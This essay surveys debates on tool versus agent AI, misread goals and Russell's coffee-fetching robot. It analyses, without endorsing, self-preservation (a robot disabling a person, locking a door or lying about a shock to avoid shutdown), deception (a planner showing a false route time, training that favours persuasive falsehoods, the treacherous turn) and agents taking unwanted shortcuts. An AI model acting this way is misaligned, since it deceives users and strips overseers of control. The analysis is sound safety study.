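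The search can't work as written, because no computer can go through all possible actions. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner needs a shortcut such as A*. On harder problems, a program must settle for a plan that is merely good. Which plan it finds depends on its search method as well as the user's request, so the plan may have features nobody asked for.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue against Karnofsky's account of the prediction function. Karnofsky expected programmers to copy the way people predict things and run it on better hardware. But people can't solve any given cube in 20 moves by thinking harder in the usual way. By Yudkowsky's account, it took about thirty years of mathematics and programming to develop a method that could, and that method works quite differently from a brain. To make better plans than humanity has, an AI must also be able to do original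 research and write its own software. Step 1 of the tool's instructions, "find the best action", would then include a great deal of independent work, which is very different from adding up travel times on a road map.

Explaining the result is also hard. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If the AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold into the right shape. The user has to take such answers on faith or tell the program to prefer plans that people can understand.

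That preference creates its own dangers, because the objective now includes the user's state of mind. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that there is no cure and that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes this and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the report was accurate because the patient did die soon. A program that optimised only for the outcome might give the patient false information if that led to a better score.

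Yudkowsky also denied that software normally needs a person's permission to act. Computers move data around in memory without permission, cars adjust the fuel mixture and correct skids without it, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve. People notice the software they interact with and overlook the rest. Programmers include a person in the process when that person's advice is worth the delay, which it often isn't.

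He used the rest of the reply to defend his institute, arguing that it was hardly negligent not to discuss tool AI when famous AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not thought of it as the obvious answer. He also thought a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent, because both contain a world model and some representation of what people want. He did not claim that a safe tool was impossible, and he admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when an AI's plans have to go through a human.

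### A route planner that can see the driver

Readers of the critique found a simpler difference between Google Maps and a general AI. Google Maps doesn't manipulate its users because its model of the world doesn't include them. It predicts how long a road takes to drive, but has no information about what a driver will do after seeing the route.

A comment below *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* points out that the pseudocode doesn't specify whether the prediction function predicts what happens if people carry out a plan or what happens if the program *outputs* it. In the disease example, the function must predict what happens if the program outputs the plan, because the report cures nothing until the patient reads it.

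Suppose a driver can take a motorway in 38 minutes or a country lane in 30, but dislikes the lane, which is unlit. An ordinary planner scores each route by its travel time, so it recommends the lane. The wording on the screen can't affect these scores.

Now suppose the company notices that drivers often ignore good advice. Its engineers score the planner on how long trips actually take and train it on records of what drivers did after seeing different screens. The planner now chooses between screens instead of routes. If the driver rejects the lane and takes the motorway, the trip lasts 38 minutes.

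| What the screen shows | Chance that the driver takes the lane | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| Lane 30 minutes, motorway 38 | 40% | 34.8 minutes |
| The same times, and a warning that the lane is unlit | 20% | 36.4 minutes |
| Lane 30 minutes, motorway 50 (false) | 90% | 30.8 minutes |

The planner chooses the false screen. It searches no better than before and still only displays information, so it remains a tool by Karnofsky's definition. If the engineers allow only true statements, it chooses the top screen and leaves out the warning. The driver had a good reason to avoid the lane, but the objective measures only minutes.

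The engineers could prevent this by going back to the old arrangement, in which the program picks a route without considering the driver's reaction and displays it according to a fixed rule. This is a point in Karnofsky's favour. Yudkowsky's disease example shows that a program can mislead people when it chooses its reports for their effects, but not that every tool will do so.

However, the fixed rule doesn't stop a general tool from recommending bad plans. One reader imagined a superintelligent car whose owner wants to reach Albany as fast as possible. The car clears the road by sending emotionally manipulative emails to everyone else who might have driven that day. Other readers correctly objected that this car is an agent. A tool would only have recommended sending the emails, and most owners would have refused. But owners can refuse this plan because it is short and obviously bad.

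### AIXI and the choice of comparison

Karnofsky then tried to make the discussion more exact by using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which no computer could run. AIXI considers every program that could have produced the inputs it has received so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. It uses these programs to predict future inputs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

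In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky suggested how programmers might turn a workable approximation of AIXI into a tool. The program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form, and answer questions about its effects. Fixed rules would determine the printout and the answers, so the program would not choose either one to advance a goal. People would examine the policy, adjust the objective if anything looked destructive, and carry it out themselves once the policy looked safe. After many successes, they could automate more of the process.

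Yudkowsky replied that AIXI can't represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. Its models are arbitrary programs that predict inputs, and nobody knows which part of such a program stands for a person or a house. Its objective can therefore refer only to the inputs. For example, a designer who wanted a clean room could only ask AIXI for a camera picture of one.

He didn't think fixed rules for answering questions would work either. Suppose a grandmother is in a burning house, and one of the two plans to get her out would destroy her music collection. A program with no data showing that she values the music may not mention the loss. If it lists every effect of the plan instead, the list will never end. To give a useful answer, the program needs a description of what people care about, and working that out was already much of the institute's goal.

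Karnofsky answered that developers of ordinary software had overcome such difficulties many times. He couldn't have understood Google Maps' internal calculations, but he could get the information he needed from the map. Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each player picks a favourite group of past cases, puts AI in it, and refuses to discuss the details. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares AI to technologies that improve exponentially, while the economist Robin Hanson compares it to the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky's own example was the winning entry in a Netflix competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anybody could easily say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of finding out.

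The charge was a little unfair because, as another commenter complained, Yudkowsky defined the game so that anyone playing it was already reasoning badly. Past software is some evidence, and Karnofsky was entitled to ask why future software would be different. But Google Maps was a poor example. A driver can understand a route at a glance because it is a line on a map and most drivers care about only a few of its properties, whereas a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals can't be shown in such a simple picture.

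### Dangerous searches and dangerous plans

Bostrom discussed tool AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He sorted possible superintelligent systems into four types, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* calls "castes". Oracles answer questions, genies carry out commands, sovereigns pursue open-ended aims, and tools aren't designed to pursue goals. Bostrom doubted that tools would remain a distinct category. A powerful tool would probably work by searching for solutions that meet some criterion, and he saw two ways this search could cause trouble.

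A general AI that works like Google Maps might game its specification, and this becomes more likely as its search gets stronger. The search itself might also become dangerous. A sophisticated program has to plan its own work, deciding what to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computing power, and its plan could come to include getting more computing power. Bostrom concluded that it might be safer to build an agent on purpose, with goals that people can inspect, than to let one emerge by accident.

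A fixed computing budget and no network connection would make the second problem much less likely. But these are ways of boxing an AI, and Karnofsky had said his tool wouldn't need a box. Boxing also doesn't prevent harm from the answers themselves. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's worries about oracles, including the possibility that an oracle's responses will steer its users towards easy questions. An oracle has an incentive to do this only if its objective covers its future performance, so a program that starts afresh with each question and scores only that answer doesn't have it.

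Even then, *Tools versus agents* points out that an AI with no preferences can produce plans that favour using the AI in particular ways later on. Suppose the best plan for curing a disease takes ten years and requires consulting the tool every month. The plan will also include steps to keep the tool running and well supplied with data, so the people who follow it will pursue an instrumental goal on the tool's behalf.

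The writer Veedrac made a more general version of this argument in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). Veedrac describes a very capable language model that seems harmless. It predicts text, has no goals, remembers nothing between answers, and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts it for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

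In the story, the owner sensibly doesn't run it. If he had, it might have crashed or placed many orders for paperclips. It might also have improved itself, with each copy of the model finding a weakness in the system and writing code to fix it, until the system became a powerful agent. This could have happened without the model wanting it, because the model was good at finding effective answers and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips.

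Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from strong plans, no matter who carries them out. A model whose owner insists on advice for a human-run factory may help invent self-replicating machines, which could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. Veedrac concedes that agents are still dangerous, and that people without an agent find it easier to hold back.

This concession matters because the owner in the story prevented the disaster by reading about ten lines of code and deciding not to run them. Karnofsky was counting on users to make that kind of decision. The essay is more convincing about a user who goes through hundreds of such answers a day, or who can't tell what the code does. It also assumes that the best answer to an ordinary request is often a dangerous one. That seems doubtful for a request for paperclips by tomorrow, since buying them from a shop will usually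 be enough. It seems much more plausible for a request like "make our company the largest in the world".

### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, which had begun to fund work on the risks he had doubted. In 2012 he had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for ignoring these risks. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that the difference between tools and agents had seemed a strong candidate for such a reason. When he got to know the field, he found that most researchers had not thought about the question. The longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, adds that he hadn't seen any AI researcher use his argument.

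Their silence is weak evidence about whether the argument was right. The same document gives two better reasons to doubt it, based on how people had begun to build AI. The first is that with reinforcement learning, an agent may be much easier to build than a tool. The second is that Karnofsky had relied on a program that could display its reasoning, but deep learning produces large networks whose calculations nobody wrote by hand, so it is extremely hard to see how they reach an answer. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

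He later gave a deeper reason in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Suppose a person trains a system to answer questions by approving good answers and rejecting bad ones. The person judges 1,000 answers but holds mistaken beliefs about 20 of the questions. A system that always answers correctly wins approval 980 times, while one that says whatever the judge will believe wins approval all 1,000 times. The training therefore favours the second system, although nobody wanted it to. Having experts check some of the answers would help, but the training would then reward whatever convinces the experts.

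This is the same case as the planner that can see the driver, except that no engineer decided to give the system that ability. The system may have no explicit rule for predicting its reader's reaction, but its training selected answers based on the reactions they got. A fixed display rule can't remove the resulting bias, because it is already in the answer.

Karnofsky was describing what would happen if developers took no special precautions, and he assumed systems capable enough to learn a complicated rule about their judges. A weaker system might learn to be honest because that is simpler. Even so, he had changed his mind since the tool proposal and now thought that ordinary training could make a question-answering system deceive people. He was also very sceptical that the whole world would refrain indefinitely from building dangerous systems. He now works at Anthropic, where, according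 to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he helps design its policy on the risks of more capable models. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if people remain reckless.

### Which of his premises survive

Karnofsky's claim that programmers can separate scoring from acting has partly held up. They can still build a system that only returns an answer, such as the route engine that Google sells to developers. But he also expected the tool to show its user a list of actions, with the score and predicted results of each. A language model trained on examples needn't contain such a list. If its user asks for its reasons, it produces more text, which may or may not describe how it arrived at the answer.

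His claim that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone is true if neither the objective nor the training rewards the program for how its reader reacts, a condition he didn't state. Google's route search seems to meet this condition for a single trip, since it learned from the roads that drivers took and scores roads rather than what appears on the user's screen. No system trained on people's approval meets it.

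He was wrong to expect that people would hesitate to connect tools to anything, and that tools would therefore remain the normal form of software. Google has connected a general model to Google Maps itself and lets it phone businesses. He was largely right that people would develop AI by building and testing systems, without waiting for a theory that proved them safe. He had hoped this method would be safer because developers would be able to see what their programs were doing, but they adopted it without that ability.

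The human check is still useful when a person can recognise a bad plan, as with the emails to other drivers or Veedrac's ten lines of code. It is much less useful for the cancer protein, where nobody can follow the reasoning, but people would gain the most from a superhuman adviser in such cases.

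## The machine told to make people happy: would it misread the instruction?

People can't check the hardest plans of a superhuman adviser, so they would need a machine that aims at what they want from the start. Critics of the AI risk argument often think this is the easy part, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand its instructions. They usually have in mind a story in which somebody tells a very powerful AI to make people happy, and it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure.

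In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore collected several versions of this scenario to attack them. In Muehlhauser's, the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In Yudkowsky's, an AI learns to recognise happiness from photographs of smiling faces and later fills the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Bill Hibbard, whose ideas Yudkowsky was criticising, objected in 2006 that this machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet can't tell a smiley from a human face.

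### Understanding an instruction and having a goal

In 2012 a critic who wrote online as XiXiDu cited Google Maps in the dispute. When somebody asks it for directions to McDonald's, it picks the destination the person meant. Speech recognition also works well without understanding the concepts behind the words. XiXiDu asked why a superintelligence would do worse when told to "make people happy". Another reader replied that Google Maps makes some very inconvenient mistakes and that a human travel agent would do much better.

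A bigger weakness of the example is that a request for happiness lacks three advantages of a request for McDonald's. The request for McDonald's has few possible meanings, engineers built the search to find the right one, and a driver taken to the wrong place will notice.

XiXiDu also argued, more ambitiously, that a highly intelligent machine would want above all to act correctly. It would therefore settle any vagueness in its goal by working out what its makers most probably meant, much as a believer tries to work out how to follow God's law. Kaj Sotala, who worked for the Singularity Institute and had written the draft that XiXiDu was criticising, answered that an AI's program is the AI itself, not something the AI interprets. Similarly, people get hungry without first considering what hunger evolved for and deciding whether it would be appropriate. Sotala added that if he discovered he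 was a robot, built by a scientist for the scientist's own purposes, he would not want to rewrite his values to suit the scientist.

XiXiDu and Sotala were describing different machines. Suppose a machine's objective is to do what its user means, and the user asks it to make people happy. A better understanding of the request will then lead to better behaviour, as XiXiDu expected. Now suppose that the programmers tried to put happiness into the objective directly and wrote a measure of pleasure in the brain. The machine considers two plans:

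| Plan | Pleasure score | Machine's prediction of whether the programmers would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Treat depression and shorten the working week | 60 | Yes |
| Put everyone on a dopamine drip | 100 | No |

Both predictions are correct. The machine still chooses the drip, because the objective *U* contains only the pleasure score, and the programmers' opinion is just another fact in the world model *M*. None of the other three limits helps, since this machine can consider any plan, understands people very well and acts for itself.

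The obvious remedy is to build a machine that does what its user means. Rob Bensinger, in a 2013 essay that answered Loosemore among others, argued that a superintelligence can't help its programmers do this. They have to write its objective at the start, while it is still too simple to understand them, and it will keep pursuing that objective after it becomes clever enough to see their mistakes. They could tell it to adopt better values later, but they would have to code this instruction too, with some test for what counts as better, and the test might be wrong.

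Knowing what somebody meant is therefore different from being motivated to do it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical agenda gives the example of humans, who know that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore tried to show that no superintelligence could behave like the machine in the story. His argument has five steps:

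1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts may not match anything definite in the world, its information may be out of date, and it has to cut long searches short.
2. When its programmers protest that they never meant the drip, it has strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong this time.
3. It could carry on only if it had to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". (*Critics attack this premise.*)
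4. A machine that knows it is fallible but has to act as if it were infallible contains a contradiction.
5. Therefore it would break down, or redesign itself to remove the contradiction, before it could threaten anyone.

Loosemore also asked why a machine would ignore overwhelming evidence only on this occasion. If it had always done so, it could hardly have become superintelligent.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply, denies that Yudkowsky ever assumed such a doctrine. Yudkowsky expects the machine to listen to the protest, understand it and accept that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. In the table above, the protest confirms the right-hand column but doesn't change the pleasure scores. The machine can doubt every belief it has about the world without doubting its goal, because a goal isn't a belief. Premise 3 therefore fails for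 a machine whose objective is a fixed measure of pleasure. This machine wouldn't have been reasoning badly all along either, since its predictions about physics, medicine and people could all be excellent.

Optimisers already produce absurd plans even when their search works correctly. One commenter recalled that the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer design him a weight-loss diet, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. The program had solved the problem exactly as Dantzig had written it. His wife Anne could laugh at the answer because it had no effect until someone acted on it.

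Loosemore makes a stronger argument when he proposes "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult its programmers before it acts would rewire them before consulting them. It wouldn't if the program required consultation before every action. But if the program treats their approval as a score to maximise, rewiring their brains is one way to raise it. Yudkowsky's warning is about the second design, so it doesn't refute Loosemore's proposal, but it does show how easily a safeguard can go wrong.

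Loosemore was also right to question the kind of machine he thought the stories assumed, and this mattered more later. That machine reasons with explicit statements and maximises an explicit number, and he doubted that anyone would get it to human level. He preferred networks in which a great many weak constraints influence each decision at once, as in the human brain, and he cited the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples. Today's language models are much closer to these networks than to the machine he was attacking. The human examples are less reassuring about safety because, as one reader pointed out, some people kill others.

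### Pinker and Russell on conflicting goals

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the story requires foolish engineers as well as a foolish machine. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they assume engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but stupid enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders of understanding. Pinker argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, rather than an extra that engineers might forget to install. He says the same of the ability to interpret what a speaker intends, and adds that a robot would respond to "kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy.

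Earlier in the same article, however, Pinker argues that a clever machine need not want power, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". If so, a machine could also be very good at interpreting people's intentions without wanting to fulfil them.

Pinker debated Stuart Russell in a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He pointed out that even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter, so nobody would design an intelligent machine around a single goal. Russell called the number of goals a red herring, because any set of goals amounts to one ranking of possible futures. In the simplest case, the machine gives each goal *g* a weight *w* and adds them up:

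$$U = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_k g_k$$

The machine may balance the *k* goals it was given perfectly, but it gives no weight to anything else. Russell's example was the colour of the sky. Lists of human values leave it out because nobody is debating whether to change it, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a more extreme omission in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that shared every human preference except the one for novelty would repeat the same "best" day for ever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could almost surely also stop the AI before they had finished. Russell accepts that adding more goals reduces the risk but considers it a broken way to design AI.

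### What gradual testing can show

Pinker also argues that engineers test machines before they trust them. His *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) cites the record of safety engineering, noting that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument with their paperclip-fetching robot. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that such testing doesn't depend on luck, because it is how organisations normally adopt technology. They also expect agents that pursue a single crude objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

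This is a very good argument about machines that misread instructions. Suppose an over-literal machine has a 5% chance of giving itself away on each small task. Its chance of getting through 100 tasks is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The effect on a tester's opinion follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}\times\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}$$

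If a good machine always passes, a tester who initially saw a 10% chance that the machine was over-literal should end up putting that chance below 0.1%.

We would learn almost nothing from the same 100 tasks about whether a machine was deceptively aligned. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that such a machine would behave well while it was weak, because its makers could switch it off or change it if it misbehaved. He called its change of behaviour, once it could resist them, the "treacherous turn". Until then it would pass the tests as reliably as a good machine, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance of deception before the tests should still think so after the machine passed.

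Bostrom also gave an example without deceit, in which an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant, so it seems to behave better as it becomes more capable. Then it works out how to implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. *U* has stayed the same while the option set *A* has grown, and the earlier tests were accurate for the options the machine had then. Gradual testing could still catch this fault if new options arrived slowly and the first bad choice did limited damage.

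Russell expects some early warnings of this sort, and told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. But he doubted that testing could give much confidence. Intel tried billions of calculations on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. Testers of a powerful AI would have to consider every way it might use the world to reach its objective. Pinker answered that the same complexity would hold the machine back, because it couldn't foresee people's reactions either and would have to learn about the physical world by slow experiment. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could go from harmless to unstoppable overnight, but it is less reassuring about a machine that gains power gradually and has learned what its testers look for.

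### What language models have changed

For years nobody could check whether a general AI would take ordinary instructions literally, so people argued from parables. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that produces any outcome its user specifies. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be further from the building's centre, and the device throws her out of it. The device also has a regret button, but a burning beam crushes the user before he can press it.

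Large language models don't usually make this kind of mistake. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), thought this should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic. He argued that they had expected it to be hard both to specify what people value in a form a machine can use and to get the machine to pursue it. He thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to solving the first problem, because it could judge the morality of an outcome described to it nearly as well as an average person.

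Barnett restated his point a year later because many readers wrongly thought he had claimed that GPT-4 cared about people, or that the three had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them. His point was that around 2015, people who worried about AI often expected a general system to follow its stated goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme, whereas language models generally carry out instructions as their users intend. This supports the design claim to some extent, since over-literal reading was one of the gross faults on its list and engineers now largely avoid it.

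In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never since 1996 thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human wishes because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions.

That is a fair account of what he expected from a superintelligence, but it doesn't address the timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has acknowledged that neither of them predicted such good language ability so early. His 2013 argument assumed that programmers would have to fix the objective before any machine could understand them. Programmers now have machines that understand them well but are not yet superintelligent,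 and can use them to help specify the objective.

It is less clear how much this helps. One commenter summed up Barnett's idea as a short piece of code that asks GPT what is good, and Barnett approved of the summary. A critic answered that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, while a language model can be part of the machine that makes the decision.

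A model's judgements may also be good enough for conversation but make a poor objective. Suppose a model misjudges one plan in a thousand. Somebody who asks it about a single plan will probably get a sound answer, but an optimiser that searches a million plans for the highest-rated one will come across about a thousand misjudged plans. If the model rates even one harmful plan above all the good ones, the optimiser will choose it. The model's rating is a proxy objective, and a more powerful search is more likely to find its errors.

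It is hard to say what would count as evidence that a language model cares about what people want. One commenter asked the critics how they knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with Yudkowsky on the history, granted that current models do care about people's preferences, but was concerned about whether this would last under much stronger optimisation. One encouraging sign would be models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without separate filters. This is a more useful test than asking a model ethical questions, because it measures what the model does under pressure.

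Salib and Goldstein attribute the models' common sense to the way companies train them. A model that learns by imitating human text picks up roughly human goals along with human ways of reasoning, and it doesn't behave like a maximiser. But reasoning models go through a second stage of training that rewards them for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that can look alien to people, and they warn that the human-like goals may drift. Since they wrote this in May 2025, some AI agents have taken shortcuts even though the agents could tell that their users didn't want them to, and a better understanding of the instructions would not have prevented this.

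## The coffee-fetching robot: can safeguards be written into the objective?

Since a machine can know what its users want without aiming at it, designers might try to add the missing restraint to its objective as a safeguard term. The usual test case is Stuart Russell's coffee problem. A robot has to fetch a cup of coffee, but somebody might switch it off before it finishes, and it has a button that disables this person. The robot's option set includes the button, its world model covers the person and the off switch, and it acts without asking anyone. Of the four limits in the first section, only the objective could keep it from pressing the button.

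### When the robot presses the button

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off first. A robot that leaves the person alone can expect 0.99 points. Pressing the button guarantees the coffee but has a cost, *c*, perhaps for the electricity it uses. The robot presses it if

$$1-c>0.99,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad c<0.01$$

The robot disables the person when the penalty for doing so is 0.001, but not when it is 0.05. In Russell's version, pressing the button carries no penalty, so the robot presses it however small the chance of a shutdown. Russell's point was that the calculation includes no fear of death or wish for power.

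The motive is weak, though, because avoiding shutdown is never worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee to this robot. A robot with a longer job has a much stronger motive. If it fetches one coffee a day for 100 days, with a 1% risk each day of a permanent shutdown, it can expect to fetch about 63 cups instead of 100. It would give up as many as 37 cups to remove the risk.

A safeguard term could subtract 1 point whenever the robot disables somebody. With *c* at 0.001, pressing the button would then score 1 − 0.001 − 1 = −0.001, so the robot would leave the person alone. Any penalty above 0.009 would be enough, provided the robot expects to receive it. If the program that applies the penalty detects only one in 200 of these acts, the expected penalty is only 0.005, and the robot presses the button again.

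A very large penalty causes a different problem. Suppose it is 1,000 points, and a robot crossing a busy kitchen has a 0.2% chance of knocking somebody out by accident. The expected penalty for setting off is 2 points, twice what the coffee is worth, so the robot never fetches it.

Even a penalty of the right size covers only what it describes. Here are the robot's options with the 1-point penalty in place and two more ways to avoid a shutdown:

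| Action | Chance of coffee | Cost | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| Disable the person | 100% | 0.001 | 1 | −0.001 |
| Lock the person out of the kitchen | 100% | 0.002 | 0 | **0.998** |
| Say that the off switch gives electric shocks (false) | 99.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.997 |

The robot locks the door to avoid being shut down. If its designers penalise locking doors, it lies instead. Their list of penalties has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown that would gain the robot more reward than it loses, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Boudry suggests that any resistance to shutdown should set the reward to zero. That rule covers every case when stated in English, but somebody still has to write the test that decides whether a robot shut the door to keep a person out or to keep the heat in.

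### The 2019 debate

In September 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. LeCun linked to it on Facebook, Russell answered with the coffee problem, and several well-known researchers joined in. A reader saved the thread under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun gave five replies, and the coffee problem is a fair test of them.

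| LeCun's reply | What it changes in the coffee problem |
|---|---|
| Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no more reason to protect itself. | It limits the motive to one cup, but the robot might press the button before then. |
| Only somebody "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. | It blocks the actions that the terms cover. |
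| Competent designers would include a way to add new terms later. | It lets people deal with the locked door after they have seen it, if the robot accepts the change. |
| Any machine is physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. | It raises *c*, because attacking people is risky. |
| A specialised machine built to stop the rogue one would win, given similar computing power. | It raises *c* further, but the guard machine needs a good objective too. |

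LeCun compared Russell's argument to saying that cars without brakes will cause deaths. He wrote that this is true, but that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He had used a similar comparison in the 2016 post that Muehlhauser answered. The comparison suits the penalty for disabling people, which is as obvious a precaution as a brake, but not the locked door, because a car doesn't search for ways to keep moving while its driver is braking.

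LeCun's best reply is probably that engineers can add terms to the objective later. He has since built much of his research around machines whose objectives include guardrails. He expected mistakes, and recalled that early cars had no seat belts and that early jetliners lost wings. He also pointed out that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas societies can only influence people with education and laws. But an update that makes the robot fetch less coffee lowers its expected score just as a shutdown does, so a robot that can predict the update has the same reason to prevent it. The reply therefore works only if the original objective already stops the robot from interfering with updates.

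Zador questioned whether harming people would be the best plan. A robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, perhaps from other robots built to protect people. An all-powerful one could choose from countless other plans, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador compared the killer robot to somebody who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is a correct but unlikely answer.

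Russell replied that disabling the person is the best plan in the problem as he defined it, and that people also want to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. I would be surprised if many real robots had a penalty for violence below 0.01, so Zador seems right about violence. But his force field, like the locked door, would still stop people from switching the robot off, so his argument gives little reason to think an uncontrollable robot is less likely.

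LeCun also argued that goals a machine derives from its main objective are much weaker than built-in ones. The example supports this, since the robot would give up only a hundredth of a cup of coffee to stay switched on. But even a weak motive will determine what the robot does if nothing in its objective weighs against it.

LeCun cited Facebook's replacement of its ranking objectives as proof that companies correct their mistakes, while Russell took it as proof that they make such mistakes in the first place. When LeCun wrote that threats to humanity's existence have to be designed as such, Russell brought up fossil-fuel companies. They weren't founded to damage the climate, but in his view they foresaw the damage decades ago and outmanoeuvred the people who tried to stop it.

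Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, thought the dispute came down to whether people can deal with the gap between a machine's objective and what they value. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success and Russell was not, given the stakes. Bengio himself thought it was reasonable to hope for success, but he was not certain of it.

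Bengio also made a technical objection to one of LeCun's later proposals, that equally powerful AI systems set the objectives. LeCun had in mind something like a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another judges them. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network optimises against it, the output collapses into a single kind of image that the judge rates highly. A learned safeguard term could fail in the same way.

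### Is a modest goal enough?

LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee suggests giving machines small goals they can finish. The standard objection is Bostrom's example of a machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips, which can always check its count again. Jason Crawford, in an essay for his site, The Roots of Progress, sees no reason to build a machine that keeps checking, since the extra checks would be a terrible investment. Companies want systems that weigh costs against returns, and even a real paperclip factory would be trying to make a profit.

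A small calculation shows when the checking stops. Suppose a correct batch is worth 1 point, there is a 1% chance that the first count is wrong, and each check finds and fixes 90% of the errors that remain. The *n*th check then adds

$$0.009\times 0.1^{\,n-1}$$

to the expected score. If each check costs 0.0001 points, the machine checks twice and stops, because a third check would add only 0.00009. If a check costs a millionth of a point, it checks four times. Making checks a hundred times cheaper adds only two of them. If they are free, the machine never stops.

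Bostrom and Crawford therefore agree more than they seem to. Bostrom's machine keeps checking only while its objective doesn't penalise checks, and Crawford's machine has an objective that does. A commenter below Crawford's essay points out that somebody has to write that penalty into the objective. The commenter compares a machine without it to a student who rechecks the same exam answers for the sixth time because there is nothing else to do in the remaining minutes.

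The commenter also warns that a machine may find a way around the cost. If it can earn money to spend on checks, gathering resources pays for itself. The objective also has to include the right costs. A factory's accounts include the electricity for each check, but may leave out the noise that keeps the neighbours awake.

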